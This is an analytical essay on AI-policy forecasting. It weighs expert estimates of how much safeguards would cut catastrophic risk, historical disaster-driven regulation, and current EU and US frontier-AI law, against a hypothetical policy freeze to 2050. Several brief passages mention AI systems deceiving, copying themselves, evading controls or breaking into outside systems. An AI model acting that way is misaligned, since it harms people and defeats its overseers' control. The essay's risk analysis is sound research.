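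Summaries can also mislead. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that the institute's blog post on an earlier LEAP wave lost the nuance of the full report.

Human forecasters have mostly underestimated AI capabilities, and LEAP's panel may be doing so too. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues noted that most of the panel's forecasts implied much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies were predicting. Todd found that those leaders had been only slightly too optimistic about recent progress.

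Forecasts of politics may be less accurate than forecasts of technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that reason in written notes, then AI agents, and roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. The social and political predictions mostly failed. AI propaganda grew less than Kokotajlo feared, and the internet did not split into separate ideological versions. *AI 2027*, a later scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, has been fairly accurate on technology, but China has not merged its AI laboratories as the scenario predicted for mid-2026.

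In each of these political cases, the forecasters expected a change that didn't happen. The cases are weak evidence that there will be little new AI policy, because a list of failed predictions leaves out the changes that nobody predicted. Nardo's evidence also comes mainly from two works that share an author, and only the prediction about China concerns what a government would do.

Nardo lists the public's response to warning shots among the questions that now matter most and that nobody can answer by extending a trend line. People who forecast AI catastrophe still have to assume some answer. Nardo says the group behind *AI 2027* officially takes no position on politics and treats the political response as an external input to its models.

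## Studies of how much safeguards would reduce risk

A freeze does harm by blocking safeguards only if they would have worked. The formula with warning shots represents this effectiveness as e, the share of the risk that strong rules would remove. The illustrative cases used invented values of 0.5 and 0.8, and nobody has measured e for an AI catastrophe. Several groups have come closer by asking experts to compare a world with extra safeguards to one without them, but only for outcomes much less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

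### Twenty-four risks with and without mitigation

The largest comparison, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may change their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 experts rated each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

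The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 under two scenarios: "business as usual," with no new safeguards specific to AI, and "pragmatic mitigations," in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Under pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Even then, all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance.

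The last column of the table below shows how much of the catastrophic risk the mitigations would remove, calculated from the published averages. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether people misuse them or an AI system uses them by itself.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
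| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

These probabilities are far higher than the 1% that the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey gave for an AI catastrophe by 2030, even assuming rapid progress. Much of the difference comes from the threshold. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, while LEAP's threshold for deaths was about 830 times higher. Saeri and colleagues' full severity scale, which MIT FutureTech published online, also counts a total surveillance state or "global democratic collapse", even if nobody dies. Their figures are averages, which a few very worried experts can pull up, whereas LEAP reports medians. The 24 risks also overlap, so their probabilities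 can't simply be added together.

The shares of risk removed are more useful here than the probabilities themselves, and they cluster around the 0.5 in the "modest response" case. But the scenario's wording partly produced that result. It described a "cost-effective" effort, which by definition achieves something, so an expert who accepted the premise could hardly answer that it would achieve nothing. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short because they thought a specific budget would anchor people's answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different sets of policies, and they did not ask which measures would work.

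The answers also look suspiciously uniform. Average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale for each of the 24 risks, which range from toxic content to misaligned AI. One would expect this if many experts believed that effort generally helps and applied that belief to each risk.

Competitive dynamics, or races between companies or states to release systems that are unsafe, fell by the largest proportion in the table. Governments are probably better placed than companies to reduce this risk because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, a developer who slows down for safety bears the cost alone, while everyone shares the benefit. Power centralisation fell least. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk," because the companies that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. For such problems, Saeri and colleagues suggest remedies such as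 competition policy and labour protections. A freeze would block new laws of both kinds, though neither does much to prevent mass deaths.

### Which laws the experts would choose

An expert can assume that someone will adopt sensible measures without saying which ones. In January and February 2025, Romanosky and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked 24 US experts in AI technology and policy to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might give developers reasons to lower the risk of a catastrophe. Over three Delphi rounds, the experts rated both the desirability and the feasibility of most categories as uncertain. By the last round, they thought most of the categories were less feasible than they had at the start.

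The two categories the experts found most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They found mandatory safety standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. If they are right, a freeze would forgo little risk reduction, because it mostly forbids the measures they found least promising. Companies could still adopt voluntary standards and pay outsiders to report flaws in their models, although a statutory safe harbour, which would protect those outsiders from legal action, would need a new law.

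A low ranking is ambiguous, however. An expert might rank mandatory audits low because they think audits would catch nothing, would slow useful work, or would never pass Congress. Only the first reason lowers e. The last lowers q, the chance that governments adopt strong rules, and Congress's opposition could change quickly after a disaster.

Another panel viewed audits more favorably. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on whether 27 measures would reduce four large-scale risks, assuming that the law required the measures and developers carried them out well. The experts valued outside audits before a model's release because outsiders can be unbiased. They had more doubts about developers' own risk assessments, since a developer has an interest in concluding that its model is ready to release. Some added that audits alone might miss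 complex or long-term risks.

The two panels may not disagree. Someone can believe that a well-run audit would make a model safer, but that the United States won't require one or would run it badly. That person would give a fairly high e and a low q, and so would expect a freeze to make only a small difference.

### Safeguards against an engineered epidemic

Estimates for named safeguards are rare, and the most detailed ones concern biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought that AI would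 not reach this level until after 2030, but the researchers then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already had.

In a separate scenario, AI enables half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that scenario at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers had to keep the weights of frontier models private and guard against jailbreaks, and major economies required companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove 68% of the total risk and nearly 90% of the risk that AI had added.

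A difference of less than one percentage point a year adds up by 2050. If the same risk applied in each of 24 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 26% without the safeguards and 9% with them.

Some of that protection could exist during a freeze, because developers can defend their models against jailbreaks without any new law and DNA sellers can choose to screen their orders. But an attacker needs only one seller that doesn't screen and one capable model that anyone can download, so safeguards that cover most of the market may provide much less than most of the possible protection. Biology is therefore one of the better cases for the view that a freeze is dangerous. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* identifies model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical choke points, and judges present US measures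 ill-equipped to prevent AI-enabled biological threats.

Experts seem less sure what to do about cyberattacks, which LEAP's panelists named among the most likely causes of a major harm event. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a survey about worms, which are programs that spread between machines by themselves. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they imagined that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write break-in code as good as an elite team's. Yet they disagreed about which policies on releasing and safeguarding models would reduce the risk most. One reason may be that someone writing a worm doesn't need to order anything from a supplier who could refuse.

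### A 2023 forecast of how governments would react

The 30% and 10% in the "modest response" case are forecasts of the chance that the US would limit computing power by 2025. The 30% assumes that a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first. Both figures come from a two-day workshop that Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in leading AI development. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the results. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part, but only five or six answered each question on average.

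A "moderate catastrophe" could be much milder than the name suggests. It was any disaster, or series of disasters within 30 days, that led one senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Participants put the chance of one by 2030 at 80%, compared with 2% for an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity. An incident that barely met the definition would not do much to persuade Congress to act, so the 30% probably understates the response to a very alarming one. The deadline was also less than three years away, while a freeze would block rules for 24 years. Both points suggest that r1, the chance of strong rules after a warning shot, should be higher than 0.30. However, the forecast is conditional rather than causal, and if an early AI disaster occurred, AI might already be advancing fast enough to prompt limits anyway.

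Workshop participants also made rough estimates of how much some rules would reduce risk. They gave a 90% chance that AI agents would learn to improve themselves repeatedly by rewriting the software around them. They estimated that a rule against programs calling their own underlying model in ways that allow this would lower the chance to 67%, and that adding a ban on publishing the most powerful models would lower it to 60%. By these estimates, even rules designed for this one danger would remove only a quarter to a third of the risk. Participants gave a 7% chance that the first rule would exist by 2027. Multiplying that by the quarter of the risk it would remove gives an e × q of less than 0.02, though a longer horizon would raise this figure.

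Participants expected limits on computing power to increase the number of leading developers, since the richest could no longer pull ahead by buying more chips. More developers could mean a fiercer race, but participants thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh that risk.

The United States had set no limit on training runs by 2025, which is consistent with both forecasts, since both made limits unlikely. Participants gave only a 15% chance that the government would adopt a milder measure by 2026, requiring developers to report large training runs. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, five months after the workshop's results came out and without a disaster to prompt it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a freeze that began in 2024 would have preserved it.

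The workshop's questions about domestic policy concerned the federal government, but much of the activity since then has been in the states. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Romanosky and colleagues also expected that progress was more likely to come from the states. A freeze would stop a great deal of lawmaking, but the 2025 count includes laws on deepfakes and biased decision-making as well as rogue AI, so it is unclear from the count how much of that lawmaking bears on catastrophe. At the federal level, the export-control directive of June 2026 covered only two models from one company, so it was narrower than the ban on publishing powerful models that the workshop had considered.

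### From a five-year scenario to a freeze until 2050

The studies differ in almost every respect that matters for estimating e:

| Study | Who answered | What they compared | Period | Outcome | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts | Business as usual and pragmatic mitigations | 2025–2030 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in damage or similar | 39–58% for the five risks above |
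| Romanosky and colleagues | 24 US experts | 11 categories of law and policy | Next 5–10 years for federal action | Catastrophic harm caused by AI | No estimate |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 46 experts, 22 forecasters | Cheap virus-making with and without two safeguards | 2028 | Over 100,000 deaths | 68% |
| Aldred | 5 or 6 people per question | Self-improving agents with and without new rules | Rules by 2027 | Self-improvement, not a harm | 26–33% |

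In the MIT study, the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities is 12% in the pragmatic scenario and 21.5% under business as usual, which is almost four-fifths higher. This difference exaggerates the effect of a freeze, because business as usual also rules out new safeguards by companies, and the mitigations are certain to happen in the pragmatic scenario. To forecast the effect of a freeze, a forecaster has to multiply the mitigations' effectiveness by the chance that governments would have adopted them.

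Suppose the unconditional forecast is 6% and e is 0.44, the figure from the row on dangerous capabilities. Under the formula, a freeze then raises the risk to 6.7% if governments would otherwise respond as in the modest case, and to 7.8% if they would respond as in the strong one. With the biorisk study's 0.68, the figures are 7.1% and 9.4%. If companies would achieve half of the 0.44 without any new law, the 6.7% and 7.8% fall to 6.3% and 6.8%. An e of 0.44 would raise the frozen risk above 10% only if strong rules were otherwise certain.

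The dates also differ. The MIT experts considered existing practice as of September 2025, while a freeze starting in December 2026 would also keep everything governments adopted in between. The experts' forecasts stop in 2030, and more than 90% of the risk that AI models forecast by 2050 comes after that year. Five years is barely enough time to pass and enforce a major law, so mitigation could look more effective over a longer horizon. It could also look less effective if AI advances faster than lawmakers can revise the rules.

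### A laboratory test of the experts' judgment

Nobody can check the estimates for 2050, but one experiment tested a judgment similar to those in the biorisk study. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict, before the results came in, how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

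The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group, compared with 16% for the superforecasters. After respondents saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

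Blocking a model's help can prevent only the harm that the help would have caused. The trial found that AI apparently gave novices almost no help with these tasks in mid-2025, so anyone who overestimated the help would also have overestimated the benefit of blocking it. The trial suggests that a world in which AI has made half of non-experts capable of producing a virus was further off than many experts thought. The forecast fall from 1.25% to 0.4% assumed that such a world had already arrived, so the trial does not refute it. Models have also improved a great deal since the trial, and experts had previously underestimated o3. Parry and colleagues found that respondents would raise their estimate of outbreak risk to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial showed that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

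Both Delphi panels consisted of specialists rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. These biases probably inflate the 21.5% more than they distort the 44%, since someone who doubles their estimate of the risk in both scenarios leaves the proportion unchanged. But a worried specialist may also have spent a career working on safeguards and overestimate how well they work.

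The hardest part is extrapolating from these thresholds to the death of a tenth of humanity. Screening DNA orders and blocking jailbreaks work best against amateurs, but killing 830 million people might require a government's resources or an AI system able to evade the controls on its own. Against such opponents, e could be much lower than 0.68. However, a larger attack usually takes more steps, and each step is another chance for a safeguard to stop it.

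## What followed disasters in other fields

Nobody can yet observe how governments would react to an AI disaster, but we can see how they reacted to reactor accidents, harmful drugs and epidemics. Those cases are evidence about r1 (the chance of strong rules after a warning shot), how long such rules take, and how much of the danger they remove.

### How a disaster becomes a law

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later defined it precisely enough to measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Birkland's definition covers events that are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or show that harm is possible, affect a definable place or group, and become known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which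 ones will lead to action. The definition would include an AI system shutting down a city's power grid in an afternoon, but not a chatbot slowly damaging its users' mental health.

Kingdon's theory explains why attention alone is not enough to change policy. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarizes the theory as three processes that run more or less separately. Attention jumps from one problem to another. Specialists spend years working on proposals, trimming and revising them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable. Elections and shifts in public mood change what the people in power want. Now and then a pressing problem, a finished proposal and a willing government coincide, and a "policy window" opens. Someone with a proposal ready must then present it as the answer before attention moves on, and most windows close unused.

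The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. School shootings in the United States also draw enormous attention but do not often change policy, because each side of a bitter dispute fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

The theory is better at explaining past laws than at predicting new ones. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge complaints that researchers use its terms loosely, and it is easy to judge in hindsight whether a window was open by whether a law passed. Still, the theory implies that if a window for AI rules opened in 2032 and governments could not act, it would close long before 2050, so the freeze would eliminate that opportunity rather than postpone it.

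### How often disasters change policy

In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) found no association across 85 countries between natural disasters and improvements in policies for reducing disaster risk, although famous cases make disasters look like a reliable cause of reform. They counted the floods, storms and other natural disasters in each country from 2007 to 2011, along with the deaths and economic losses, and compared these with the country's long-term average. They measured how much policies had improved by 2011–2015 using governments' ratings of their own progress on a five-point scale.

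Countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters improved slightly less on average than other countries. Chile and Japan, for example, both had unusually deadly disasters, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements and Japan reported almost none.

About three-quarters of the countries did report better policies over the period. In the warning-shot formula, r1, the chance of strong rules after a warning, was roughly equal to r0, the chance without one. A freeze on disaster policy would therefore have prevented a good deal of improvement in these countries, but mostly ordinary progress rather than reactive regulation. If the same were true of AI, r1 in the "strong response" case would fall from 80% to 10%, the value the case assumes for r0, and the frozen risk would fall from 10.5% to 6.5%.

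The comparison with AI is loose. Governments assessed themselves, and they already knew about floods. They would learn something new from a first large AI disaster, whereas another flood is mostly a reminder of a risk they have decided to accept. On the other hand, DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that single events seldom create an opportunity for policy change and that experience has to build up over several. If so, any one AI incident would do little to prompt action.

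### When warnings led to international agreements

A national law does not bind developers in other countries, so it matters whether disasters lead states to agree on shared rules. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, reviewed the history of such agreements. It chose discrete, well-documented cases that often come up in discussions of AI governance and that differed in how much cooperation followed. The four main cases are the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the thinning of the ozone layer, and COVID-19. All but Three Mile Island led to a new binding agreement.

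The review also mentions events with weaker results. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 led only to a non-binding action plan, and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to calls for better coordination but no treaty. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, states strengthened the existing International Health Regulations. The review does not count this revision as a new agreement, but a freeze would have blocked it too. Three out of four is not an estimate of r1, because the review's cases were chosen partly to get a mixture of outcomes.

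It concludes that an agreement is more likely if a trusted international body already exists, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' political incentives are aligned, and a workable solution is ready.

The ozone case met these conditions best. Chemists proposed in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and for ten years the industry lobbied successfully against regulation. In 1985 scientists discovered a hole in the layer over Antarctica. By then the UN Environment Programme had a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes, so it came to support the rules it had opposed. Countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the world has since phased out 98% of the damaging substances compared with 1990 levels. This is the best evidence in the review that rules adopted after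 a warning can remove nearly all of a danger. A policy freeze starting in 1985 would have been extremely harmful, even if DuPont had sold some of its substitutes anyway.

Four main cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matter most, and the review calls its findings a rough map rather than a predictive model. Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, reached similar conclusions from a partly different set of cases. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, all the major economies had failing banks at the same time, and their central banks and finance ministries already had the expertise and authority to act. The US Dodd-Frank Act and the Basel III rules on bank capital followed. The 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but it led to very little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction.

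Chatham House thinks an AI crisis would be most likely to produce lasting rules if it hurt all the major powers equally. If it hurt only one of them, the others could treat it as somebody else's mistake, or even an advantage.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz announced in November 1961 that thalidomide, a popular sedative, might be causing severe birth defects. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with them. An American company had applied in 1960 to sell the drug in the United States, but Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. Morton Mintz reported her decision in the Washington Post on July 15, 1962.

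Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill and had led hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of high prices and misleading advertisements, but FDA historians write that few people in Congress listened. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962 to revive the bill. The FDA drafted new provisions for it, Congress passed it unanimously on October 2, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10, which was 87 days after the Post's article.

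Before the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object in time. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* explains that the new law required companies to get the agency's approval first and to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Companies also had to get informed consent from trial participants. The final law left out the price controls Kefauver had originally proposed.

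Economists dispute whether the 1962 law did more good than harm. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single drugs a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the decade after. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, calculated that patients lost far more from useful drugs that never arrived than they saved by not buying useless ones, a net cost equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. Charles Hooper and David Henderson go further in a Cato Institute article (2024), quoting two drug researchers who believed the law would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. Kelsey had kept it off under the old law. On this view, existing powers had provided the protection, and a freeze on drug policy in 1962 would have saved lives.

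But this argument leaves out how thalidomide reached Americans. While its application was pending, the company gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients in a loosely run trial. The FDA linked the drug to 17 births of deformed babies. The 1962 law required companies to submit their trial plans to the FDA and doctors running the trials to record who received the drug. A freeze would also have blocked these rules, which addressed the failure that harmed Americans. It could therefore have done harm even if the law's critics are right about the burden of proving effectiveness.

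### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left the area. After a presidential commission reported on the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made major changes to operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979 the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and compared their performance so that operators would put pressure on one another. Foreign governments studied the accident and changed some of their practices, but they signed no treaty because the harm had stayed within one country. The Option Space judges that the American reforms improved safety and also raised costs. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors, and regulators approved no new commercial ones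 until 2012.

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. Soviet officials kept quiet until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, states had agreed on two binding conventions, one on giving early notice of a nuclear accident and one on helping the country affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made this speed possible because it had lawyers who could draft treaties and experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

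Both conventions deal with what happens after an accident, and neither makes a reactor less likely to explode. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers the safety of the plants themselves, was not adopted until 1994. Counting the 1986 conventions as strong rules would give a high r1, but e, the share of the risk those rules removed, would be small.

A freeze on nuclear policy from 1979 would have blocked the new American regulations and all three treaties, but not the American industry's own institute or the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which operators around the world modeled on that institute and founded after Chernobyl. Voluntary bodies like these are the best historical evidence that companies would replace some of the protection lost to a freeze. But nuclear operators had an unusually strong motive, because one operator's accident could turn the public against every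 reactor.

### Sputnik

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, Americans already knew about the Soviet hydrogen bomb and the test of a long-range Soviet missile that August. Sputnik made these facts frightening, because a country that could put a satellite into orbit might soon launch one carrying nuclear warheads. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act within a year, and by 1959 the annual budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. Here too, the proposal to spend more came before the shock. Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War, had wanted the foundation to start with $33.5 million a year, but its first full-year budget was $3.5 million.

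Kingdon's mechanism worked smoothly in this case, and it sped up a race. A freeze on science policy in 1957 would have cost American schools and laboratories a great deal of money, but it would also have slowed the American response in the missile race. An AI incident that seemed to prove a rival was ahead could prompt a similar rush. A freeze would then block new public money, although companies could still spend their own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds that even a disaster that didn't suggest a rival was ahead could speed up a race if each side trusts its own AI more than its rival's. The worse a disaster would be, the more each side wants to keep the other from deploying first.

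Reacting to one danger can also weaken protection against another. Research by Birkland, summarised on the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* page, found that the US government's focus on "homeland security" after the September 11 attacks in 2001 reduced its attention to natural disasters. This weakened its ability to manage them, as became clear during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

### COVID-19

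COVID-19 was a clear warning about pandemics, whatever people concluded about laboratories, but it led to little binding prevention. DeLeo and colleagues tracked mentions of new diseases in the Congressional Record and the New York Times from 1995 to 2020, and found that COVID-19 increased them far more than earlier outbreaks had. Between March and August 2020, Congress enacted eleven laws in response, including a $2 trillion relief package. These laws funded relief, testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes, but none was aimed at preventing another pandemic. The study ends while the emergency was still under way, so it doesn't show whether Congress learned more later.

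The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020. Its members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025. Nobody has direct power to enforce the agreement, the United States has stayed out, and states have yet to settle how they will share samples of dangerous pathogens. The Option Space counts it as a binding agreement with serious limitations. Chatham House is harsher, concluding that the pandemic produced little or no lasting international architecture for similar threats. Both point to the dispute over the virus's origin, which let governments blame one another. The WHO existed before the crisis, as a relevant international body had before Chernobyl, but it was already weak and could not enforce anything.

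A freeze on new pandemic policy from January 2020 would therefore have blocked little prevention, at least for the first five years. It would have blocked far more relief, because Congress could not have paid for free tests or sick leave. Whether it would have delayed vaccines depends on how strictly it limited the use of existing emergency powers. The FDA authorised the vaccines under powers that were already in law, so it could have done the same under a loose reading of the freeze. *Peltzman Revisited*, a study of the costs of FDA regulation, finds that faster vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

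### How well the comparison with AI holds

People who write about AI tend to cite disasters that led to change, which makes reform look more likely than it is, and they tend to cite sudden events. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, where calls for more evidence helped industries delay regulation. If the harm from AI builds up gradually, these may be better comparisons than Chernobyl. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence about AI risks, so that nobody can use ignorance as a reason to wait. A freeze would also stop governments from adopting these rules.

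Speed is another difficulty. The quickest responses in the historical record all relied on years of earlier work:

| Rule | Event that drew attention | Delay after the event | Earlier groundwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law, 1962 | Newspaper story on thalidomide | 87 days | Senate hearings from 1959 |
| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | Reactor explosion | 5 months | IAEA, founded in 1957 |
| National Defense Education Act, 1958 | Sputnik | Under a year | Bush's proposals of 1945 |
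| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Discovery of the ozone hole | 2 years | Chemists' warning of 1974 |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | COVID-19 | Over 5 years | Health regulations revised after SARS |

With AI, the delay may matter less than whether the rules still fit the technology when they take effect. The same chemicals were damaging the ozone layer in 1974 and 1987, whereas AI developers replace their best models within months. The Montreal Protocol was designed to start with modest limits and tighten them, and a similar design might suit AI. During a freeze, however, such limits could tighten only automatically, as some banking rules do. Banks that score above certain thresholds of importance to the financial system face closer supervision and have to hold more capital.

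Rivalry between states makes AI harder to regulate than most of these other fields. The Chernobyl conventions did not require either side in the Cold War to give up a weapon, and DuPont's substitutes made the ozone treaty cheap to comply with. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is a more encouraging precedent. The American and Soviet governments both knew they had come close to a war that would have destroyed them. They set up a direct line between their capitals in June 1963 and agreed in August to stop most kinds of nuclear tests. Wider treaties on nuclear weapons followed in 1968 and 1972.

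Rivals may also sign agreements and break them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection system, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. How well inspectors could check an AI treaty depends on the technology. RAND suggests that a system like the one for nuclear technology might work if dangerous AI needs substantial resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes widely accessible, RAND considers the governance of genetic engineering a closer model.

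Without an effective agreement, a freeze blocks only national rules, and those rules may leave much of the danger untouched. Suppose that in the "strong response" case the countries that pass rules account for only half of the risk. The value of e then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the frozen risk falls from 10.5% to 7.6%.

The record is also less reassuring about warnings than about disasters. Chernobyl was close to the worst that a reactor accident can be, so the warning shot for nuclear power was Three Mile Island. It led to good rules in the United States, but they did not prevent the accident in Ukraine. SARS and Ebola were warnings of a pandemic, and the reforms that followed them did not stop COVID-19. Thalidomide was a true warning for the United States because most of the harm happened abroad, and the whole world had time to act after the ozone hole was discovered. After Chernobyl and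 COVID-19, governments could still write better rules for the next accident or virus, but rules written after an AI catastrophe would come too late to affect the forecast.

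## How governments have responded to AI incidents so far

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into outside companies' systems, and the US government forced a developer to shut off its two best models. By early December, Congress had passed no binding safety law for the most capable ("frontier") models. California had passed several, and the European Union (EU) had begun to enforce one it adopted in 2024. But most of those laws were already in progress before the incidents, and the direct responses to the incidents were mostly voluntary or relied on existing legal powers.

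### The rules a freeze would preserve

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93, and fine the developer if it refuses.

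In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A freeze would fix whichever timetable was law when the freeze began. Which timetable applies hardly matters for catastrophic risk, because the proposal would not delay the duties for systemic-risk models.

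The 10^25 threshold matters more because equally dangerous models will fall below it if developers learn to build them with less computing power. Changing the threshold requires a new legal act, which a freeze would stop. The Commission can also designate smaller models individually, and it could continue to do so under the loose reading of a freeze.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and summarize for the state the risks from models they use only internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor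 signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027 and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure, and SB 53 gives California no power to stop a release.

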